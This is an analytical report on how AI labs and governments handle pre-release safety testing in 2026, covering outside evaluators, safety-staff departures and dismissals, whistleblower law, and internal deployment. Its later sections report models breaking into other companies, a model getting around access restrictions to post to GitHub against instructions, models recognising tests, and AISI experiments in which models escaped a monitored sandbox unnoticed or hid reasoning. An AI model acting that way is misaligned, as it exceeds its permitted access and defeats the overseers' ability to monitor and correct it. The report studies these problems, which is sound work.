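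In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it gives officials no formal power to block a release if they dislike the test results. But that same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

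The US government can delay a release, which no private evaluator can do, but it is very hard to tell what would lead it to do so. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November officials were withholding information about how the framework works. A company that disagrees with the government's testers may not know what standard it has to meet, and the public can't tell whether a delay was about safety.

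Most recently, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and no published term appears to let an auditor delay a release.

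An auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own procedures. For Linnet, an auditor could compare the records of the biology tests with the version awaiting release, but that would help less if everyone had followed a procedure that allowed too little testing. The timetable is also odd, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the people who might check them.

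### Whether evaluators can be independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) attacked this comparison. He argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

Gyges's main evidence about how close evaluators are to AI companies comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that the rules for accountants would generally treat auditors as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. AI safety is a small field, and the people who know enough to find a fault in Anthropic's tests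 have often worked or socialized with the people who wrote them. A stricter rule would remove some conflicts of interest but would also exclude some of the best evaluators.

METR responds to such concerns with a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models and tokens, the units they charge by. Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Some of the outside assessors OpenAI offered to pay in 2025 declined payment.

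These safeguards deal with money fairly well, but access is a harder problem because donors cannot supply it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much access to grant next at about the time it reads Transluce's first report. That could influence how the report is worded, even if nobody makes a threat.

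Publication rights give outside evaluators some protection. If OpenAI cut off Transluce after a harsh report, Transluce could tell the public, and OpenAI would look as though it had something to hide. But a company could instead let an agreement expire quietly and choose a gentler evaluator, which would be much harder to criticize.

The record so far is mildly encouraging. Apollo gave Anthropic blunt advice, and METR publicly rejected the evidence in a report even though the report's author could have vetoed the review. But neither case was the hardest kind, because Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic could replace, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. There appears to be no public case of a company releasing a finished model after a private evaluator told it, shortly before launch, that the model was unsafe. We don't know whether evaluators have never reached that conclusion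 or have reached it without saying so publicly.

Gyges's complaint about staffing is also fair. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, where about 200 work on safety, according to Kolter's testimony. Six people can check a few important claims thoroughly, but they can't follow every test of every model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

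He went too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has found and published real errors in Anthropic's work. But he is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since the law he proposed in November would require evaluators inside the leading companies. This would protect their access but not necessarily give them any say over a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if evaluators' findings "carry little weight in actual decisions", the assessments may achieve little.

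## Safety staff who resign, are dismissed or report outside the company

Employees who speak out may lose their jobs, and until May 2024 anyone leaving OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned. Some safety staff have criticized their companies anyway, usually as they left. California and the European Union now protect people who make certain reports, but neither system clearly covers a complaint that a company tested a model too briefly.

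### Jan Leike and OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of its superalignment team, resigned. The team's task, according to Fortune (2024), was to find ways to control an AI more capable than all humans combined. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman six months earlier. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected its safety culture.

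Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

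Leike's complaint was about resources and priorities. He did not say that OpenAI had tested a particular model badly, and his team worked on systems that did not yet exist. But a safety team needs computing power now to develop the tests that later releases will require.

Leike could criticize OpenAI so openly partly because the company's restrictive exit contracts were about to end. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was most of their pay. The practice went back to at least 2019. It became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He was willing to give up equity worth about 85% of his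 family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely. Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. It did not release those whose contracts also barred OpenAI from criticizing them.

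These contracts make it hard to learn much from OpenAI's earlier history. Someone who left quietly in 2022 might have been satisfied with the company's testing, or might have kept quiet because they had signed one of these contracts.

Employees still had to keep company information confidential after the ban on criticism ended. Leike could say that safety came second, but a former tester who wanted to prove it would need the test schedule, the checkpoint records or the messages asking for more time, all of which belong to OpenAI. This may be one reason departing staff often complain about culture, which they can describe without disclosing documents.

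In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, also tried to loosen this restriction. Their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which several signed anonymously, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers.

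In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff discuss those risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

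The last demand was the most difficult for a company to accept, since each employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An independent organization would have made going public less necessary, because a tester with doubts about Linnet could have shown it the confidential test records instead of giving them to a newspaper. If all the companies had agreed on such a body in 2024, OpenAI's most bitter dispute of 2026 might have been much easier to resolve.

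### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He knew the company's release approval process unusually well. According to Reuters, he worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

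He acknowledged that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (quoted by Constantin), but thought this could not continue as AI became more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its models from going rogue during tests. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also asked readers to imagine AI agents locking up hospitals' computers like ransomware gangs that never sleep.

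It is easy to see why repeated launches would worry the person who wrote the reports. Suppose that each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one in 12 launches is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A company can lower the 5% by fixing every fault after it appears, but a more capable model may bring new faults and raise it again. That is unacceptable if one failure could shut down hospitals.

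Robinson instead wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and aviation, using layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Suppose the example above had two more layers of protection, each stopping 90% of the failures that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the chance of a serious failure would drop to 0.05% per launch, or about 0.6% over 12 launches.

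It is hard to make safeguards independent of one another. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a single fault could have defeated both the model's good behavior and OpenAI's monitoring of it. Nuclear engineers also have to plan for common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables every backup generator, but they understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. Robinson seems to have accepted this, since The News International reports that he also called for a new science of controlling dangerous autonomous systems and thought new laws alone would not be enough.

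OpenAI told Reuters that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It could cite the September pause in training and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled five days before the essay appeared. The cancellation is the stronger example because researchers found the fault before the public could use the model. The pause came after a failure, which is much closer to the trial and error that Robinson described.

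He also praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He criticized the system they worked in, and Reuters does not report that he named any of the 12 launches as inadequately tested. If he thinks the tests behind one of his own safety reports were too short, naming that report would help outsiders more than the general argument, but his duty of confidentiality may prevent him from giving the details.

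### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days before Robinson's essay. The cases have little in common beyond their timing. Robinson chose to leave, and OpenAI responded to him by defending its safety practices, but it accused the three researchers of misconduct.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement: "Our investigation confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

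Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes The Wall Street Journal's account of the investigation. In September, a news article revealed that Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the chats used disappearing messages.

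The researchers deny breaking any rules. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, in a four-page letter published on October 8, they denied being the source of the article about Astra or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Each also separately described the reason OpenAI had given for firing them.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
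|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; work with other companies on keeping AI monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it |

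Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed all three had violated its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

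Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the violations it says it found. Wang's account gives the company some support on one point, since reading an executive's email has nothing to do with METR, but it does not establish that she did anything wrong. The disappearing messages are also ambiguous, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. Their deletion removed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

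OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal reports that weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI had also faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three people outside the company.

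The case for the researchers is that their jobs required them to talk to outsiders. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt then worked, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. That did not authorize every private conversation with them. But if Korbak broke the rules while doing work that OpenAI had assigned him, his former colleagues need to know how. Otherwise they will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

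The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the company instead signed METR up as one of its first embedded assessors in November.

None of the three claims that OpenAI fired them for opposing a particular launch, so the connection with pre-release testing is less direct. They had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning visible to people, and OpenAI had just released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

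On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter also cites an earlier dispute that bears more directly on testing, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives' answer was that OpenAI needed quick testing to keep to its release schedule.

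The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so it is at least third-hand for readers of their letter. If it is accurate, it is one of the clearest cases of a schedule taking priority over an objection, and events soon supported the objectors. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on August 31.

### What Mrinank Sharma did and did not allege

Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic and left in February 2026. He published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter is weak evidence that Anthropic was neglecting safety, though newspapers often cite it as such.

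Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he did not say why he was leaving. He planned to study poetry. In his letter, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, inside Anthropic and in society at large. Tech Brew (2026) quotes his remark about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and notes that the dangers he had in mind went beyond AI.

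Sharma did not name a model, a shortened test, a broken rule or a manager who had overruled him. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month after relying on its staff survey, and dropped its commitment to pause about two weeks after he left. The timing is suggestive, and he may well have known about both, but he did not link his departure to either, so others should not assume a link.

News stories often group very different departures together. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that the company would eventually exploit the intimate things people tell a chatbot. That is a serious concern, but it is unrelated to whether OpenAI tests its models long enough. The safety leaders who left xAI around the time of the dispute over Grok's image tools gave no public reason.

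### What the law protects

California's SB 53 offers AI safety staff the most specific protection in the United States. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would almost certainly include the red-teamer who doubts Linnet's biology tests, but probably not a contractor, an outside evaluator or a designer who thinks the model flatters people.

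These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An AI company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and damage on about the same scale as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

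The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This is rather slow for a release dispute. If Linnet's red-teamer files a report three weeks before the launch, the first monthly update could arrive after the model is public, and the board might not hear of the report until the following quarter.

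An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This burden of proof would matter in a case like the October dismissals, where the two sides disagree about motive. But the law would not protect a message to Greenblatt or METR, because neither is on the list of recipients, and it does not protect a conversation with a journalist.

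No court appears to have decided how SB 53 applies to a complaint about testing. Judging from the law's text, much would depend on how the complaint is worded.

| What the red-teamer reports about Linnet | Protected under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of testing was too short | Probably not | The law sets no minimum, and the report identifies no specific danger |
| The company skipped a test that its own framework requires | Probably | The largest developers must follow their published frameworks |
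| The company published that it tested the release version, but it used an older checkpoint | Probably, if this was materially misleading | The law bars false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk |
| In the last session, Linnet gave usable help with a biological weapon, and the launch is on Thursday | Very probably | A specific and substantial danger |
| Linnet encourages users' delusions | Probably not | Harmful, but unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk |

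SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe in a particular danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. That helps in the middle rows of the table, but not in the first, where employees say the testing was too short. They usually mean that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and they want more time to find out whether there is a particular danger to report. The staff who pleaded for more time on GPT-4o would probably not have been protected for that alone, even if SB 53 had existed then.

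A careful employee could try to recast the first complaint as one of the others by arguing that two weeks was too short to meet the testing standard in OpenAI's framework. The case is arguable, but the employee would be risking their job on how a judge interprets vague wording.

EU rules fit these cases slightly better. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they choose. The EU's general whistleblower rules have explicitly covered such reports since August 2026. They protect contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public after the authorities fail to act.

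The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and its code of practice calls for giving evaluation teams adequate time. An employee who reports that testing was too short could therefore be reporting a suspected breach, though what counts as "adequate" is open to dispute. Protecting that employee is harder, because most of the people who test these models work in California or London. The AI Office can read a report from San Francisco, but it is doubtful that European law could protect the sender's job there.

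In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover contractors and former employees, prevent companies from making staff sign away their rights, and protect reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It has the same gap as California's law, because it also requires the danger to be specific.

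### How much a departure proves

A resignation is good evidence that someone disagreed strongly, especially when the person was prepared to lose most of their family's wealth over it, as Kokotajlo was. But the size of the sacrifice shows only that the person was sincere, and someone sincere and well informed can still be mistaken. Leaving can also have benefits. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, though he may have done so only because he thought the safety research was better there.

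A count of departures is an imperfect measure of how many staff object to their own company's safety practices. In an article about an exodus of safety staff, Fortune named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including the cofounder John Schulman. Schulman also went to Anthropic, but wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI, so counting his departure as a protest would contradict his own account. A departure may also be a response to another company's failure. NPR reports that the break-in by OpenAI's models contributed to a resignation at Anthropic.

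We hear much less from people who stay. In October, the public heard from four of the people who have worked on safety at OpenAI, all of whom had just left. The others may think the testing is adequate, or may think it is poor but improving and want to take part in the next decision. Some may be afraid, or waiting for their shares to vest before a public offering. Since they haven't spoken publicly, we can't tell whether 5% or 60% of them share Robinson's view.

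Current employees occasionally speak as a group. More than 1,000 staff of the leading AI companies signed the July letter on pacing AI development, which used a term that Wang had coined, according to her and her two colleagues. Signing is safer alongside a thousand others, but a letter that so many could support was bound to be general, and it did not address whether any particular model was ready.

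A company could find out what its quieter staff think by running an anonymous survey before launch, asking everyone who tested the model whether they had enough time and what they had to leave out. It could then publish the totals in the system card. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 shows how much the wording and follow-up questions matter. But even from a rough count, such as 31 testers satisfied and nine not, the board and the public would learn how widely testers shared a concern, which they can't learn from a resignation.

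## The debate over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic

In earlier disputes, testers mostly wanted more time before a launch, but by November 2026 some people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that any amount of time would be enough. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November 24) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

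Its headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which is stronger than what the sources told Axios. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious debate, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and Mills does not say what share of them agrees with the sources or how many sources work at each company.

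There is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The evidence that they are hard to control comes from known break-ins and anonymous accounts of internal tests.

### What to do with the models

One option under debate is to keep future models inside the companies. This would stop criminals from using them, but it would not stop the models from causing harm on their own. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that a research model OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Staff would also presumably use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so development might speed up while the public saw less of it.

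The companies could instead sell narrow products for business, science or mathematics. If Linnet were excellent at mathematics, customers might send it problems and receive proofs without being able to ask it about viruses or computer networks. That would limit misuse and bring in some money, but the full model would still run on the company's computers.

Stopping the training of stronger models would deal with both dangers, at least for models that do not exist yet. The objection is that rivals would continue, which is also why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if rivals did not.

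Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. This fear has some precedent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that executives set aside two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI has since paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down", according to thezvi.

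OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about internal use, since its own models broke into three companies during testing. But that is not a reason to release a model. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous for the public could accept everything Anthropic said and conclude that the company should not have trained it. Neither reply, as Mills quotes it, explains what evidence would show that one of these models is safe enough to release.

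### Why more testing may not settle it

When OpenAI's safety teams asked Mira Murati for more time to test GPT-4o, they assumed they would learn something from the extra days. That assumption is weaker if a model can recognize a test and behave well because of it.

Britain's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, because a model can consider this possibility and still behave exactly as it would otherwise.

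Suppose an unsafe version of Linnet would misbehave in 10% of situations like those in the tests, but never when it recognizes a test. The rule of three gives the approximate number of clean tests needed to reduce such a model's chance of passing them all to 5%.

| Share of tests Linnet recognizes | Chance that it misbehaves in a given test | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30 |
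| Half | 5% | 60 |
| 96% | 0.4% | 750 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

The third row is based on AISI's figure and the worst-case assumption that Linnet behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. But the row is too optimistic in treating recognition as a matter of chance each time a test is run. If Linnet always recognizes the same 96% of the tests, only the other 4% are worth repeating.

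The reasoning a model writes before it answers is becoming weaker evidence too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could also plan something undesirable without its written reasoning showing it, though the test does not show that Astra has done so.

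AISI also told models to try to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of the runs. In 45% of the rest, it escaped without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

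Mills's sources made a stronger claim, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them. AISI's experiments don't confirm this, because the models it tested were following instructions when they left things out of their reasoning or tried to escape. The institute gave no figure for how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use, but its results make the claim more believable than it would have been a year earlier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

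More time could still help if testers used it to develop different tests. They might build more realistic situations, or study what happens inside the model instead of what it writes. But AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that the industry does "not yet know how to safely develop and deploy models that we cannot monitor". They wanted companies to stop making changes that further reduce monitoring while safety depends on it. An extra month of testing the current model would not meet that demand, because it concerns how companies build the next one.

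### When staff start using a model

If tests can't fully predict how a model will behave, a company can let a few employees use it and watch closely. OpenAI did this with a model designed to work for long periods without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior during this trial that existing tests had not caught. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access, then published the results on GitHub.

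OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

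OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment. It is better for 50 employees to find a fault than for 500 million customers to find it. But the GitHub post reached the public internet, and other people used the model's method in their own entries before OpenAI could contain it. OpenAI published its account on July 20, and the next day Fortune reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

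Staff use can also be riskier than public use in some ways. Once a model moves from OpenAI's isolated research systems to ordinary staff use, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters at a September briefing that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models lacked some of the usual safeguards when the models broke into other companies.

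Testers sometimes have good reason to turn safeguards off, but they then rely on the surrounding systems to contain the model. The decision to run such a test therefore deserves its own review, even if nobody has proposed releasing the model.

### Who approves each step at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and its safeguards.

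Before staff can use a model outside the isolated systems, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, looks again at the alerts from staff use, and brings in outside evaluators for its most capable models.

OpenAI had already moved part of the decision earlier, to the training stage. In September, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as being about a system "in a given context", so a good argument for training Linnet in isolation would not justify giving it access to the company's Slack.

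The most promising part of these guidelines for a dissenter is the dissent report, a written objection to the safety case. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once the safety case is ready, someone else writes this report to identify flaws in it and assess the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

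| Decision | Who approves it | Who else can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run | Research head or a vice president, head of safety, and chief scientist, each with a veto | Safety and Security Committee; auditors |
| Let staff use the model outside isolated research systems | Not named in public accounts of the process | Safety Advisory Group may check; Safety and Security Committee oversees |
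| Release the model to the public | Chief executive or a designee | Safety Advisory Group recommends; Safety and Security Committee oversees; board can reverse |

On paper, OpenAI's head of safety can therefore stop a training run but not a launch. This is odd, though it makes some sense if the company now considers training the more dangerous stage. The middle row is the least clear. A red-teamer who thinks Linnet isn't ready for staff use could learn from the published rules that a review exists, but not whom to persuade.

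A dissent report would have helped Google's Bard reviewers, because an objection that someone has to answer is harder to lose. But the run goes ahead if all the leaders with a veto find the answer satisfactory. It is also unclear who chooses the report's writer and whether the chief executive can override a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and there appear to be no public examples of a dissent report or a veto.

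Under the guidelines, training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run. Leaders responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI intends to include safety in their performance reviews. This might offset some of the pressure to finish on schedule, depending on how much it affects their pay.

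Anyone at OpenAI can now also propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This process would not stop a risky model from moving to the next stage, but it could make it harder for managers to keep quiet about the consequences.

If OpenAI kept its strongest models internal, some of its rules would apply less clearly. OpenAI's governance framework from May covers models deployed outside the company but only "in some cases" those used inside it, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. Transluce may not publish results about models that only staff use, so the public could know less about these models than about released ones, even though employees worry about them most.

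### Taking the dispute to government

Some employees had already taken their concerns beyond their own companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signers from OpenAI, about a third of the total.

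An appeal to government makes sense for this kind of objection because a manager can give testers more time and a chief executive can cancel a launch, but neither can make a rival slow down. The letter didn't ask for an immediate halt to training, so its signers may not all be among the employees who now think their companies' best models are unfit for release.

Management has since moved closer to the signers. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with Altman's support, and OpenAI backed mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training.

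Altman and Brockman have also proposed shared limits on how far future models may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

This would address the employees' doubts more directly than a minimum testing period, because extra weeks of testing help little if nobody can tell what a model is doing. It would also give executives less reason to argue that caution only helps their competitors. But OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold or explained how a company would pass the check, so nobody can say whether GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor, would have passed.
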